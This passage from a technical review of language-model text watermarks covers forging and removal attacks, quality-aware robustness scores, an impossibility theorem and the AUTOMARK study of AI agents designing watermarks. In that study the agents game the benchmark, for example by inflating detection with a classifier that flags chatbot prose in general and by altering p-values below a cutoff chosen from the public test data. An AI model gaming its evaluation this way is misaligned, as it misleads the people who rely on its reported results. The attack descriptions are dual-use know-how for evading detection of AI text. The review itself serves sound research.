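| Jovanović and colleagues | 30,000 marked responses, no detector | 54–97% accepted and of good quality |
| Li and colleagues | about 20,000 token queries to the marked model, with scores | 98–100% accepted, 47–64% also of acceptable quality |

The lower figures for De-Mark count only forgeries that scored at least 3 out of 5 on Prometheus, a language model built to grade text. Prometheus compared each forgery with a genuine continuation of the same prompt. This may be too strict a test, because a forger who wants to embarrass a company needs a believable text, which doesn't have to match what the company's model would have written.

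Li and colleagues also tried Jovanović's method, and the detector accepted at most 1% of its forgeries. They don't explain why this differs from the original results. In a follow-up with two-token and three-token contexts, Jovanović's group had used a stronger mark for the longer context to get high forging rates, whereas MarkSec used the weaker setting throughout. That might explain the failures with a three-token context but not those with a one-token context. De-Mark forged the same marks, so anyone who had tested only Jovanović's method would have wrongly concluded that the watermark was safe.

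The follow-up paper, *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024), offers a partial defence. A forger who learns from samples knows the colours of common word sequences better than those of rare ones. In forged text, a token's colour therefore depends on how common the sequence is, in a way that it doesn't when the real key places the mark. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a test for this pattern caught at least 91% of forgeries with 3,000 tokens of text, but only 16% to 62% with 500 tokens. A provider could pool several texts from one source to reach 3,000 tokens, but a single short forgery would often escape detection.

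The test is designed to detect learned forgeries, so it does not address genuine outputs with a few words changed. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that forgers who learn adaptively could avoid leaving the pattern, and *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) later introduced a more adaptive way of learning the key. Watermarks that don't use green lists can also be forged. *DITTO* (2025) reports highly effective forgeries of SynthID-Text, made by training another model on marked text.

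A removal score does not measure false attribution. *Watermarking* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI providers under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, sets separate tolerances for false attribution and false exclusion.

### Rankings that change when quality counts

Counting only missed detections makes a watermark look weaker than it is, because it treats ruined texts as successful attacks. MarkSec's main experiment measures the size of this effect by running five removal attacks on six watermarks, three models and three sets of prompts, with detectors set for a 1% false-positive rate. Li and colleagues recorded 26,096 attacked texts.

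The usual removal rate is the share of detected texts that the detector misses after the attack. Li and colleagues add a joint measure:

QSR = (texts that lose their mark and score at least 3 for quality) / (all texts attacked)

Prometheus again scores quality from 1 to 5. The table shows approximate averages, in percent, over the watermarks and models tested on a standard web-text dataset.

| Attack | How it changes the text | Removal rate | QSR |
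|---|---|---|---|
| SIRA | rewrites the most suspicious spans | 90 | 51 |
| LLM rewriting | rewrites everything, on a plain instruction | 87 | 69 |
| SA | replaces tokens, using the marked model's scores | 85 | 29 |
| Dipper | paraphrases | 82 | 59 |
| RW | tries many small rewrites and keeps the better ones | 79 | 36 |

SIRA led on removal by three points but trailed plain rewriting by 18 on the joint measure of removal and quality. SA had the most access of the five attacks, yet did worst once quality was counted. Against SynthID-Text on two of the models, SA removed the watermark from 186 of 191 detected texts, but only 49 of the resulting texts were of acceptable quality. Plain rewriting removed it from 178 of 192, and 170 of those were acceptable.

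Part of the fall between the two columns arises because the joint measure divides by all the texts, including those whose mark the detector missed even before the attack. SIRA removed the mark from about 77% of all texts, so the quality requirement accounts for about 26 points of its fall. The same calculation gives only about 5 points for plain rewriting.

Plain rewriting also stayed ahead when Li and colleagues set the quality limit at 2 or 4. Its lead over SIRA in average QSR was 3 points on text from Qwen2.5 (74% to 71%), but between 22 and 31 points on text from Llama and Mistral.

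The joint measure can also make a watermark look robust when its detector rarely finds it. On one set of prompts, the detector for the watermark SIR found almost none of the marked texts even before an attack. This left the attacks almost nothing to remove, so every attack's QSR was zero, as it would be for a perfectly robust watermark. Li and colleagues therefore warn readers to check the initial detection rate.

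MarkSec also tested removal attacks that first learn about the key. The best of these, B4, achieved a QSR between 60% and 83% on four green-list settings. It beat the best ordinary attack by 13 and 3 points in two settings and trailed it by 3 and 2 points in the other two. Learning about the key therefore helped much less here than in the experiments by Jovanović and colleagues. Text length may partly explain the difference. Jovanović and colleagues deliberately used texts of over 1,000 tokens, on which ordinary paraphrasing does badly, while MarkSec limited its plain rewriting to 256 new tokens.

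### How far can an automatic judge be trusted?

No humans rated the texts in MarkSec. Li and colleagues searched for empty, repetitive or unusually short outputs and inspected 251 of them with the help of an AI coding tool. Including those that failed simple mechanical checks, they found 254 invalid outputs, 20 of which had counted as successes at the quality limit of 3. Excluding the invalid outputs did not change which attack led. But the other 25,826 texts went through only the mechanical checks, which would not detect a factual error in a fluent rewrite.

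Automatic measures can also disagree. The texts that SA produced from SynthID-Text outputs averaged between 0.73 and 0.79 on P-SP, the similarity measure for which Jovanović and colleagues required at least 0.7. On Prometheus, the same texts averaged only 1.8 to 2.3 out of 5. Part of the disagreement may arise because MarkSec computed P-SP on whole texts, including any prompt they shared, which made them look more alike. In any case, similarity is different from quality, much as PSNR is different from visible damage in pictures.

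In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of 795 edited texts and used them to test how well a range of models judged whether each edit had preserved the text's quality. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 77%. It was too expensive to use in long attacks, so the researchers chose a cheaper judge that scored 70%.

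They then attacked three watermarks with long series of small edits, keeping only the edits that this judge approved. The attacks removed the mark from 26% of the texts on average. For each combination of watermark and attack, volunteers compared up to 20 of the successful results with the originals, and found only about 40% to be at least as good. Counting only those results reduced the average success rate to 10%. In the most extreme case, replacing single words removed SIR's mark 58% of the time, but the volunteers accepted only one result in 20.

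An attack like this proposes hundreds of edits and keeps whatever the automatic judge accepts, so the judge's mistakes accumulate in the final text. One-shot rewriting doesn't select for those mistakes, so the drop from 26% to 10% may not apply to it. The human standard was also strict, since an attacker might accept a text slightly worse than the original. Only ten volunteers took part, and some of the rates depend on one or two reviewed texts.

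In tests on 100 prompts, *Vaporizer* (2026) also found that every successful attack harmed the text's meaning, readability or grammar. But many texts would still be usable after a small loss of quality, so the result does not show that attackers would be dissatisfied.

### Would the attacker need the marked model at all?

Janas and colleagues did not test heavy paraphrasing, reasoning that an attacker capable of it could generate unmarked text instead. For the same reason, Harel-Canada and colleagues count a removal as successful only if the attacker is much weaker than the marked model.

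By this argument, removing a watermark helps the attacker only if the rewritten text is better than the best text they could have got without the marked model. These benchmarks do not make that comparison. Suppose a marked model writes an essay that scores 9 out of 10, and a student's paraphrasing tool turns it into an unmarked essay that scores 6. If a free unmarked model could have written an essay that scores 7, the student has gained nothing, though a benchmark might count the removal as a success because most of the quality survived.

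By this standard, some high removal rates matter less than they seem to. Jovanović and colleagues assume that the attacker already has an unmarked model, and the ones they used were about as large as the smaller of the marked models. For many purposes, that attacker could have just used the unmarked model to write the text. Tests in which a small model attacks a large model's text are more relevant. Harel-Canada and colleagues used much smaller models to edit text from Llama 3.1 70B and rarely succeeded after human review. Diaa and colleagues trained paraphrasers that were also far smaller than the marked model and nearly always succeeded, but a language model judged the quality. Neither study had people compare the rewritten texts with what the smaller model would have written unaided, so neither shows how often an attacker gained anything by removing the watermark.

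The argument does not apply to forging, because a forger wants the text to carry the mark. A good unmarked model makes forging easier. In Jovanović's tests with Gemma 7B as the forger's model, 87% to 95% of forgeries succeeded. The argument also does not apply to the removal attack on multiple keys, which recovers the marked model's unmarked behaviour instead of relying on a substitute model.

No watermark design can stop people from using another model, which is a fair reason to leave some attacks out when comparing two designs. But a high score for resisting removal doesn't measure the chance of catching a student who uses AI. If a free model without the watermark is good enough for the essay, a student who uses it won't be caught, even if nobody can remove the watermark from the other model's text.

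A removal score also leaves out the effort an attack requires, which varies enormously. In MarkSec, one attack that first learns the colours of tokens took 40 to 46 hours to process 100 texts, while Jovanović's removal method took 6 to 14 minutes and had a higher QSR in all four settings. These times exclude most of the preparation. An attacker cleaning one essay would have to do all of that preparation, including paying $42 for Jovanović's samples, but a business cleaning thousands could spread the $42 across them, making it negligible per essay.

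A removal score that ignores forging therefore makes a watermark look better than it is, especially if the watermark survives a lot of editing. Leaving out attackers who can learn the key or query the detector has the same effect. Ignoring text quality or the attacker's effort, however, makes removal look easier than it is. But correcting for quality barely improves a watermark's worst-case result, because it mainly discounts the attacks that damage the text most. In MarkSec, requiring acceptable quality lowered the success rate of plain rewriting by only about five points, to 69% of all texts.

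## Are text watermarks being designed to the test?

The Geneva group built the harshest JPEG setting in StirMark's tests into one of its image watermarks. If someone chose or adjusted a text watermark based on its suite score, and it then lost more on a held-out test than comparable untuned designs, that would be evidence that designers of text watermarks do something similar.

Outsiders usually can't tell how much a design has been tuned, since designers don't have to say how many variants they tried. *AUTOMARK* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) avoided this problem by giving AI agents a benchmark, telling them to beat it, and recording every design they submitted.

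### A benchmark as the goal

The agents ran on GPT-6 Astra (at two levels of effort), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each had a graphics card, Internet access and a software library of existing watermarks. An agent could run unlimited tests on a public version of the benchmark. For an official score, it had to submit its design to a private grader, which used different prompts and keys and returned only summary figures and the results of validity checks.

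The grader had Llama 3.1 8B write 1,000 watermarked replies of 200 to 300 tokens to questions from a public dataset. It ran the detector at a 1% false-positive rate on the unaltered replies and again after each of four attacks: deleting about half the words, replacing half with synonyms, translating into French and back, and having GPT-5.4 mini rewrite the text. It repeated this with five keys and reported the worst result. It also compared the watermarked replies with unwatermarked ones for predictability and for variety across 100 replies to the same prompt.

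The suite includes plain rewriting by a capable model, which was the strongest attack when Li and colleagues took text quality into account. But the grader did not check the quality of the attacked text. Deletion is one of the four attacks, even though few people would want an essay with half its words missing.

The first agent in a run normally had four official submissions, and each later agent had one. In a run where GPT-6 Astra had all 11 available at once, the first agent used ten of them in about four hours on one design and its variants. With one submission left, the next eight agents built and tested 15 new schemes before submitting one. Limiting submissions also reduces overfitting, because each official score gives agents a little information about the private test.

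The four runs produced 52 graded submissions for about $930 in model fees. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 came up with new kinds of watermark, while Gemini only adjusted the settings of an existing one.

### What the agents did when the checks were weak

In an earlier version of the experiment, the agents could see all the evaluation data. The only check for false alarms used 5,000 human-written English texts and one fixed key. The resulting designs had impressive scores.

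ConcordMark-v0, which is unrelated to the later ConcordMark, combined an ordinary keyed test with a classifier that the agent had trained on its own marked texts. The classifier had learned to recognise chatbot prose in general. The detector was supposed to have a false-positive rate of 1%, but it flagged 31% of unmarked chatbot replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. A later design, CathedralMark, also steered the model towards prose that the classifier would recognise.

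For OverlayMark, the agent searched for the key that gave the best results on the evaluation texts. OverlayMark's detector found all the paraphrased texts in that test but only 92% in the final benchmark, which uses the worst result from five random keys. CathedralMark's detection rate also fell by eight points, from 99% to 91%, so the choice of key may not explain all of OverlayMark's drop.

A p-value is meant to give the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high as the text being tested, but MeridianMark's detector changed every p-value below 0.0066 to one below 0.001. The agent chose the 0.0066 cutoff by looking at the public human texts, and noted in its submission that exactly four of them had p-values below it.

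These are clear cases of designing to the test, although the agents exploited the evaluation data and the false-alarm check more than the list of attacks. The final version of the experiment rejected all four designs.

### A detector that is sound on average but not with its key

The final version included three checks. One required a scheme to be distortion-free, meaning that the model's next-token probabilities stay the same when averaged over all keys. Another required the false-positive rate for any fixed text to be correct when averaged over keys.

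The third check exists because a provider normally deploys only one key. Gloaguen and colleagues give the example of a detector that uses its key to divide the vocabulary into 100 classes and flags any text whose last token is in the first class. Averaged over keys, it flags a given text 1% of the time. But if the deployed key puts the full stop in the first class, it will flag most human writing.

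They call a scheme sound given a key if, for any source H of unmarked texts and any threshold α,

Pr over keys [false-positive rate on H > α] ≤ β

If β is 5%, at most one key in 20 may have a false-positive rate above the stated rate. A designer can guarantee this by multiplying every p-value by 1/β, which is 20. The detector then flags a text at the 1% level only if the original p-value is 0.05% or less, so the average false-positive rate over all keys is at most 0.05%. If more than one key in 20 had a rate above 1%, the average would be higher than 0.05%.

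The guarantee lowered detection after paraphrasing by an average of 16 points compared with the smallest multiplier that passed the experiment's statistical test. In that test, the grader tried each of 1,000 keys on 20,000 unmarked texts and rejected a scheme if too many keys produced suspiciously many false alarms.

For comparison, the researchers used three existing schemes, AAR (their name for the exponential method), SynthID-Text, and TextSeal (a 2026 extension of the exponential method with a second key). Each calculates a token's keyed score from that token and the three before it. AAR and SynthID-Text failed the third check in this configuration.

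The likely reason is that common phrases recur in many human texts, and under one key a four-token phrase gets the same score every time. A key that happens to give those phrases high scores raises the false-positive rate for all these texts together, while another key lowers it, so the average over keys looks correct. In test results that the researchers gave the agents, all three schemes failed by an enormous margin when the score depended on only one preceding token, which fits this explanation because shorter phrases repeat more often.

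The failures were slight with three preceding tokens. Correcting AAR and SynthID-Text just enough to pass did not change their detection rates after paraphrasing, to the nearest percentage point. Without the multipliers that some agents added, 23 of the 52 submissions would have failed too.

### Two designs on new data

Gloaguen and colleagues chose two submissions for a held-out test. One of them, ConcordMark, by Opus 5, starts from the exponential method. It leaves up to 24 tokens at the start of a reply unmarked and picks one of six keys at random for the rest. Each keyed score depends on the one to four preceding words, and the program uses the shortest context that has not already come up too often in the reply. It also replaces each context word with a class of synonyms, so swapping a word for a synonym may leave the score unchanged.

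RotationFirst, by GPT-6 Astra, puts the watermark in the choice between classes of synonyms, then picks a word at random within the chosen class according to the model's probabilities. It randomly rotates the keyed scores for each reply so that answers to the same prompt stay varied. The detector isn't given the rotation and estimates it as it processes the text.

For the held-out test, the researchers took 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese prompts from WildChat and generated replies with Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Qwen3.8 27B. They used DeepSeek-V4 Flash for translation and paraphrasing. They tested five new keys and again reported the worst result, without the multiplier for soundness. The table gives the percentage of marked texts detected, first for English and then for Chinese. The last column shows how much the similarity between replies to the same prompt differed from the unmarked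 model's, in percent, so lower is better.

| Model and scheme | Unaltered | Deletion | Synonyms | Back-translation | Paraphrase | Change in variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: AAR | 93 / 89 | 7 / 16 | 8 / 22 | 66 / 17 | 57 / 42 | 20 / 15 |
| Llama: SynthID-Text | 95 / 90 | 12 / 25 | 10 / 31 | 84 / 24 | 71 / 53 | 9.3 / 8.0 |
| Llama: TextSeal | 95 / 91 | 15 / 31 | 12 / 38 | 78 / 28 | 66 / 56 | 9.3 / 8.7 |
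| Llama: ConcordMark | 96 / 91 | 34 / 61 | 48 / 69 | 89 / 55 | 82 / 77 | 5.1 / 5.7 |
| Llama: RotationFirst | 91 / 89 | 53 / 60 | 40 / 62 | 79 / 37 | 69 / 61 | 2.1 / 2.6 |
| Qwen: AAR | 95 / 84 | 4 / 6 | 5 / 11 | 50 / 15 | 61 / 65 | 18 / 16 |
| Qwen: SynthID-Text | 97 / 88 | 6 / 10 | 7 / 16 | 60 / 21 | 68 / 72 | 8.5 / 9.0 |
| Qwen: TextSeal | 97 / 88 | 7 / 10 | 8 / 17 | 65 / 26 | 70 / 74 | 7.5 / 7.5 |
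| Qwen: ConcordMark | 98 / 90 | 20 / 31 | 25 / 43 | 81 / 47 | 83 / 82 | 3.3 / 4.1 |
| Qwen: RotationFirst | 86 / 81 | 25 / 24 | 16 / 35 | 54 / 22 | 57 / 64 | 0.7 / 1.6 |

ConcordMark beat all three older schemes in each of the 16 comparisons under attack when the detector ran a language model over the text. A detector without a language model, which needs less compute, found 75% of the paraphrased English texts from Llama instead of 82%. RotationFirst kept replies the most varied, but on paraphrased texts from Qwen it did worse than every older scheme in both languages.

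ConcordMark kept its lead with new prompts, another language, a larger model and a different paraphraser. This is good evidence against overfitting to the data, because a watermark that an agent had merely fitted to the benchmark's prompts or keys would probably have lost its lead under these changes.

The test provides much less evidence about new kinds of attack, because the four attacks stayed the same, including the wording of the instructions for translating and paraphrasing. Nobody trained a paraphraser against ConcordMark, changed characters inside words or tried to learn the key. Staab and Vechev had worked with Jovanović on learning a watermark from samples, but the researchers left security out of this study.

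That omission could affect the designs. When the researchers tested components separately, shortening the context from three tokens to two raised detection from 25% to 56% after deletion and from 52% to 64% after paraphrasing. A benchmark that measures only robustness therefore rewards short contexts. Jovanović and colleagues had found that green lists with longer contexts were harder to forge. If the same holds for these watermarks, the agents had an incentive to choose designs that were easier to forge, and the benchmark scores would not have shown this weakness.

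### Did the agents' designs lose more?

The researchers report both the suite scores and the held-out results without the multiplier, so the next table can compare them for English texts from Llama. It uses ConcordMark's stronger detector, which makes ConcordMark's losses look as small as possible.

| Scheme | Deletion | Synonyms | Back-translation | Paraphrase | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
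| AAR | 19 → 7 | 30 → 8 | 92 → 66 | 41 → 57 | −11 |
| SynthID-Text | 30 → 12 | 44 → 10 | 95 → 84 | 56 → 71 | −12 |
| TextSeal | 34 → 15 | 54 → 12 | 97 → 78 | 58 → 66 | −18 |
| ConcordMark | 79 → 34 | 94 → 48 | 100 → 89 | 84 → 82 | −26 |
| RotationFirst | 90 → 53 | 86 → 40 | 97 → 79 | 80 → 69 | −28 |

The agents' designs lost 8 to 17 points more than the older schemes, partly because they started higher. AAR started at 19% after deletion, so it could not have fallen by 45 points as ConcordMark did. The paraphrasing results are harder to explain this way, since all three older schemes gained 8 to 16 points while ConcordMark lost 2 and RotationFirst lost 11.

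Overfitting would produce this pattern, but so could the difference in context length. The older schemes need runs of four tokens to survive paraphrasing intact, whereas the agents' designs can often use a pair. Suppose the new paraphraser is gentler and leaves 60% of tokens intact instead of 50%, scattered at random. The share of intact runs of four doubles, from about 6% to 13%, but the share of intact pairs rises only from 25% to 36%. A gentler paraphraser would therefore help the older schemes more. But the new replies also seem to carry a weaker mark, which would hurt every scheme, since detection of unaltered texts fell from about 100% to between 91% and 96%.

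The older schemes therefore differ too much from the new ones for a clean comparison. The component tests include a better candidate, a version of AAR with a two-token context and a different detector. With p-values multiplied by 20, this version detected 64% of paraphrased texts on the original suite, compared with 19% for the AAR configuration in the table and 75% for ConcordMark. The gaps are approximate because the 64% comes from a single key and the other two figures from the worst of five. Still, much of ConcordMark's lead over AAR seems to come from these two fairly ordinary changes. ConcordMark's replies were also much more varied than those of the two-token version. Running that version on the held-out data would show how much an untuned design with a short context loses.

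Gemini's 11 submissions would allow an even closer comparison, because all were TextSeal with different settings. The best raised detection after paraphrasing from 58% to 64% on the suite. If the tuned version had lost those six points on new data while the original's detection rate stayed the same, tuning would be almost the only explanation. But the researchers ran the held-out test only on ConcordMark, RotationFirst and the three older schemes.

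### How much could luck explain?

Choosing the best of many scores overstates the winner even if nobody exploits anything. Suppose 52 designs are equally good, each with a true detection rate of 70%, and a grader tests each on 1,000 texts with independent errors. The standard error of a score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000) ≈ 1.45 percentage points

The highest of 52 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.26 standard deviations above the mean. The winner would therefore score about 73.3%, roughly 3 points too high, and would score about 70% on new texts.

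The overstatement grows slowly with the number of designs. With 1,000 equally good designs, it would be about 4.7 points. The number of texts matters more. With 52 designs and only 100 texts, the winner would score about 10 points too high.

Because Gloaguen and colleagues' grader reported the worst result from five keys, a design with a true rate of 70% would typically score about 68.3% if all five keys were equally good. The best of 52 such designs would score about 70.3%, then fall by about 2 points on a new test scored the same way. The submissions shared prompts and often code, so their errors were not fully independent, and luck probably added less than 2 points to the winner's score.

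Luck in the official scores therefore cannot explain an extra loss of 8 to 17 points. The remaining possible explanations are that the designs really do respond differently to new texts and paraphrasers, for example because of context length, or that some designs are fitted to a feature of the suite.

### The same dictionary in the design and the attack

One such feature is the source of the synonyms. The agents built their synonym classes from WordNet, a public dictionary of word meanings, which the benchmark's substitution attack also uses. When the attack swaps a word for another in the same class, the detector may register no change. Part of the test is therefore built into the watermark, as it was with the Geneva group's JPEG setting.

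In the component tests, adding the classes to the two-token version of AAR raised detection after synonym substitution from 67% to 76%. Detection after paraphrasing, which doesn't use WordNet, rose from 64% to 68%, so some of the benefit may extend beyond synonym substitution. In a version closer to RotationFirst, the classes raised detection after substitution from 78% to 81% but lowered it after paraphrasing from 73% to 70%. These three-point differences could be due to chance, since the tests used 1,000 texts and one key.

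The held-out test could not reveal this kind of fit because its English synonyms again came from WordNet. For Chinese, the attack used a multilingual version of WordNet, which the researchers also used to extend RotationFirst's classes. A test with synonyms from an unrelated thesaurus, or chosen by a language model to suit the sentence, would show how much of the gain depends on the shared dictionary.

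### Watermarks designed by people

There seems to be no published test of this kind for text watermarks designed by people. Such a test would compare a design tuned on the usual edits and paraphrases with a similar untuned one, using attacks that neither designer had used. UPV's detector did badly in WaterPark even on unaltered texts, so a difference in settings or software is at least as likely as overfitting to explain its poor results there.

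Some designers openly train on attacks. In *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Yao and Liu (2024) train a language model and its detector together. They alternate between training the model to write text that the detector scores highly and training the detector to separate that text from other writing, each time holding the other fixed. If an attack defeats the detector, a designer can add attacked texts to the training data. Xu and colleagues report that the detector then reaches an AUC above 0.99 against heavy edits. Attacks used in training can no longer serve as a held-out test.

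Training on one attack can also help against others. The watermark in *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* (2024) hides a message by rewording a text. One version was trained on texts with 10% of their words substituted. It also did better than the ordinary version after paraphrasing, although it had not been trained against paraphrasing. Every method in the comparison still lost a lot of accuracy under paraphrasing, so the training was far from enough to make the watermark robust.

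A watermark can also score well without being tuned for robustness. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) describes two watermarks that were not optimised for it, yet under common text edits they did better than the green list and the exponential method in three of four cases. The paper attributes this sort of robustness largely to how a scheme generates its keyed random numbers from the context.

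These examples show that a watermark can score well on the usual attacks without being overfitted to them, but they do not show how common overfitting is. Researchers keep reusing the same short list of attacks, so they certainly have the opportunity to overfit.

A shared task described in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) could provide better evidence of whether watermarks are designed to the test. Participants submit software that adds a watermark to an existing text. The organisers alter the marked text with automated attacks that the participants don't know, then run the software again to see whether it finds the mark. The software runs in a sandbox that keeps no information between the two steps. If participants also published their scores on the usual attacks and said which designs they had tuned to them, anyone could check whether the tuned designs' scores dropped more under the unknown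 attacks.

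## Can a proof replace a list of attacks?

Even attacks that designers have never seen are only a sample of what an opponent could try. A mathematical proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, including those nobody has thought of. Zhao and colleagues gave such a proof for their fixed green list.

### Counting the edits a mark survives

When the green list is fixed, replacing a token lowers the green count by at most one. The earlier passage of 200 tokens, 150 of them green, therefore took 22 replacements for its score to fall below a threshold of 4, and the detector will find the mark after any 21. Inserting a red token or deleting a green one lowers the score by less than turning a green token red, so this guarantee, which researchers call a certificate, also covers any mixture of 21 insertions, deletions and replacements.

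With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, more than 10¹²⁶ texts differ from the passage by exactly 21 replacements. No suite could test them all, but the certificate covers every one, even if the attacker knows the green list.

Longer texts get larger certificates. In a 1,000-token passage with the same share of green tokens, the watermark survives any 186 edits, or 19% of the passage's length, compared with about 10% for the 200-token passage. Raising the threshold shrinks the certificate. At a threshold of 6, which Zhao and colleagues suggest as a default, the watermark in the 200-token passage is certain to survive only 7 edits.

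The formula in their printed theorem would wrongly certify 34 edits for this passage at a threshold of 4, when 22 are enough to defeat the detector. The proof leaves the factor √(γ(1−γ)) out of the z-score's denominator. The simple count above avoids this error.

A certificate against editing is useful only if the threshold also keeps false alarms rare. Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on false alarms, but its constants are too large to help with short texts. For 200 tokens with no repeats and γ = 0.5, the bound guarantees a false-positive rate of 1% only at a threshold of about 45, but no text of that length can score above 14.1. Their threshold of 6 comes from tests on real texts, where it produced no false alarms.

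### What the certificate leaves out

A paraphrase that rewords 40% of a 200-token passage changes about 80 tokens, nearly four times the certified number. In Zhao and colleagues' own tests at a 1% false-positive rate, paraphrasing by ChatGPT lowered detection from 100% to 87% on continuations of Wikipedia articles and to 44% on answers to Reddit questions.

The certificate gives no protection against forging, because it covers edits that reverse a passage's meaning as well as harmless ones.

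The certificate holds even against an attacker who knows the green list, but that knowledge can help an attacker who makes more than 21 edits. Zhao and colleagues simulated an attacker who collected 700,000 tokens from the marked model and guessed that a token was green if it appeared more often there than in human writing. The attacker then replaced supposedly green words with supposedly red synonyms. The detector's AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.93, or to 0.84 when the attacker had the true list. The replacements also made the prose much less natural, as judged by a language model. Because the attack was a crude dictionary substitution, it is little evidence of what a capable paraphraser could do with the same information.

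*Vaporizer* tested the fixed list against ordinary rewriting. It reports that its most successful attack, paraphrasing with the Pegasus model, removed the mark from 23% of the texts. That figure counts only rewrites with a z-score below zero, though an attacker could evade detection with a much higher score. The same rule would count roughly a third of the unmarked texts as still marked.

| Text | Reported success | Median z | Highest z |
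|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | | −0.40 | 2.51 |
| Marked, no attack | | 8.62 | 13.77 |
| Translated into French and back | 4% | 6.20 | 22.45 |
| Synonyms | 1% | 6.05 | 10.95 |
| Paraphrased by BART | 2% | 4.58 | 6.53 |
| Paraphrased by Pegasus | 23% | 1.21 | 3.54 |

No Pegasus rewrite scored above 3.54, so the detector would miss all of them at a threshold of 4. Even at a threshold just above the highest unmarked score, it would miss about nine in ten, if the scores roughly follow a bell curve. BART's 2% is just as misleading, because the detector would miss more than half of its rewrites at a threshold of 6. But at that threshold, it would probably also miss about a fifth of the marked texts before any attack.

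The Pegasus rewrites had almost no grammatical errors, but they scored 13% lower for similarity in meaning than an exact copy would. The tables give no lengths for the rewrites, so shorter text may explain part of the fall in z-scores. These results don't contradict the certificate, which covers only a limited number of edits.

For SynthID-Text, *Vaporizer* counted an attack as successful only if the average keyed score fell below 0.5, which is slightly lower than the 0.501 average for unmarked texts. By this rule, Pegasus had the highest success rate, at 14%, compared with 11% for the synonym attack. At a threshold that flags about 1% of unmarked texts, the synonym attack would defeat the detector about nine times in ten and Pegasus about one time in three, again assuming bell curves. The synonym attack also left about ten times as many grammatical errors as there were in the original texts.

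### The impossibility theorem

A certificate guarantees a weak watermark, which *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines as one that resists a specified set of changes. A strong watermark would resist every attacker with realistic computing power, unless the attacker noticeably lowered the quality of the content. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even if the provider keeps both the key and the algorithm secret.

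One assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a new text answers the prompt as well as the marked text does. The other is that the attacker can make random changes that preserve this quality reasonably often, and that a long enough series of these changes can turn any good answer into any other.

The attack is a random walk among good answers. The attacker replaces a short stretch of the marked text, keeps the result if it is at least as good an answer as the original, and otherwise tries another change. After enough steps, the current text no longer depends on the starting text, and therefore no longer depends on the watermark key. The detector will then flag it no more often than other unmarked text. Every usable detector needs a low false-positive rate, so the attacker will probably escape detection.

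If ε is the false-positive rate, the basic version of the theorem gives a success rate of about

(1 − ε) / 2

The attacker has to try a number of changes proportional to t/p, where t is the number of steps after which the walk's position barely depends on its starting text, and p is the chance that a change preserves quality. This version assumes that the walk works only from marked texts of at least median quality, which halves the success rate to (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the false-positive rate. If the walk works from nearly all marked texts, the success rate approaches 1 − ε. At a 1% false-positive rate, the success rates are 49.5% and nearly 99%.

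Where the theorem's assumptions hold, some attack removes the watermark and leaves an equally good answer. So if a watermark survives every attack in a benchmark suite, the suite must lack that attack and any equally effective one.

This conclusion depends on the quality constraint. Zhang and colleagues require the attacker's output to answer the prompt as well as the marked text does, but it need not have the same meaning. If the prompt asks for a story, for example, the characters' names may carry part of the mark, and the attacker can change them. Many text benchmarks and the adaptive robustness radius instead require a rewrite to stay close in meaning. The theorem does not rule out a perfect score under that stricter rule.

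Zhang and colleagues tested the attack by having a small model, T5-XL, replace six words at a time in 200-token news stories by Llama 2 7B. After up to 200 or 300 steps, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the ordinary green list and from 8.2 to 1.5 for the fixed one. GPT-4 rated the successfully attacked texts only slightly below the originals. T5-XL could not have written comparable stories by itself, since GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked text to T5-XL's own in all 40 comparisons.

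In the experiment, the attacker had help that the theorem doesn't require. The walk stopped once the z-score fell below 1.645, so the attacker consulted the detector. GPT-3.5 also checked the edits for errors, and an attacker with access to GPT-3.5 could probably have asked it to write an unmarked story.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether the starting text can still be identified after such walks. They took two answers to the same prompt, edited one of them for up to 1,000 steps, and had a language model judge which answer the result came from. Llama 3.1 70B was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models resolved the rest. The walks had not gone far enough for the theorem's guarantee to apply. But an attack doesn't always need to go that far, because a text can lose its watermark while keeping its plot or argument, as about a quarter of the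 texts did in the researchers' attacks.

They also doubt that small edits can lead from any good answer to any other. A story like *Star Wars* could hardly become one like *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time without passing through an incoherent mixture, which the quality check would reject. Larger rewrites might avoid that mixture, or the attacker could tolerate a temporary fall in quality. The attacker may also find an unmarked story among those that small edits can reach, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

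Judging quality is difficult too. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer should be no harder than writing one, so the watermarked model could serve as the judge. When Harel-Canada and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 70B, its F1 score against human ratings was 67%, ten points below that of their best judge. They acknowledge that better judges could make the attack work, and the models they used date from early 2025 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues expect AI progress to favour the attacker for this reason.

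For computer programs, *Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects that no general procedure can decide whether a program does everything a prompt asks. This rules out a perfect judge for all programs, but an attacker needs to check only one program and can make changes known to preserve that program's behavior, such as renaming variables. The paper also argues that obfuscation, which changes how a program is written but not what it does, breaks a common family of code watermarks.

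The attack is also slow. Paraphrasing a whole document took Harel-Canada and colleagues 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for 100 steps. The attacker can't calculate t, the number of steps needed, because there are too many possible texts. Zhang and colleagues concede that their attack is inefficient and value it for being general. They imagine a student with a week before a deadline and hundreds of dollars to spend on judging the edits. A single paraphrase by a capable model is a much more practical threat, and a suite can include it.

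### Guarantees from cryptography

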